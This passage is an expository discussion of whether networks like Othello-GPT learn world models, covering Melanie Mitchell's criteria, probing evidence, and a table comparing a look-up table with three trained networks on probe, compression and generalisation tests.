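In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that a world model should capture something causal about the world, be abstract or compressed rather than a large set of statistical associations, take little work to use, and bear on the system's tasks. She doubted the early claims about Othello-GPT because a nonlinear probe might compute the board by itself. She changed her mind after Nanda and colleagues published their linear probes and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result.

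She now accepts that the encoded board is causal and relevant, but not that it is abstract or efficient. If the network computes the board from many local rules, she writes, it is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles than to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She says such rules would not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board, for example.

Requiring the network to play on a larger board is a demanding test, and a correct program could fail it. A program that listed all 1,036 patterns that make a move legal on the ordinary board would apply the rule exactly there but fail on a larger one. Othello-GPT also has no tokens for the extra squares, so it would need more training in any case. A fairer test would compare how many games on the larger board Othello-GPT and a new network each need. If Othello-GPT needed far fewer, it would have learned something that doesn't depend on the size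 of the board.

Mitchell guesses that people form abstract models because their memory and processing speed are limited, and that networks may need similar constraints. The modular addition experiment fits this guess, since the networks found the general mechanism only when training penalised large weights.

### Four systems under every criterion

The table applies the criteria to a complete look-up table with one unit per history and to three trained networks.

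| Criterion | Question it answers | Look-up table | Synthetic Othello network | Championship Othello network | Manhattan random-walk network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, on new histories | Can a simple function read the state from the activations? | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, for the intersection |
| Edits and other internal evidence | Does the output depend on the encoded state? | No | Yes | Somewhat, but nobody has measured how correctly | It seems to have a faithful map and use it unreliably |
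| Compression | Does the network treat histories that reach the same state alike? | Yes | Almost always | Almost never | Half the time |
| Distinction | Does it tell different states apart? | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Yes |
| Learning a new task | Does what it learns about one history carry over to others with the same state? | No | Partly, in a similar transformer | No known test | No known test |
| Abstractness | Would its rules carry over to a changed world? | No | Doubtful | No known test | No known test |

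Behavioural tests and probes disagree most about the look-up table and the Manhattan network. The table behaves perfectly but contains no usable record of the state, while the Manhattan network behaves inconsistently even though a probe can read the location from its activations. The two criteria agree about the Othello networks, at least on which is better.

Whether the championship network counts as having recovered the game depends on how much error the criterion allows. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a probe well above chance but far from perfect can be reasonable evidence of a world model. The network has a world model by that standard, but it has not recovered the game by the standard of Vafa and colleagues.

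The Manhattan network is better described as having a local world model than as passing or failing. Its compression score is close to perfect for near destinations and poor for distant ones, so it behaves as if it had recovered the state on short rides but not on long ones.

Failing the compression test should rule out the claim that a network has recovered the state, as long as the training data make the rest of the history irrelevant to what comes next. A network that fails under those conditions is using something other than the state, however well a probe can read the board. This rule is unsafe for a network trained on human choices.

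Passing a behavioural test is stronger evidence in a larger game. A network could pass every behavioural test on tic-tac-toe by storing a table of half a million rows. In Othello, a network that passes on histories it has never seen must reuse the same computation across many of them, and probes and edits are the best available way to find out whether it is reusing a representation of the board.
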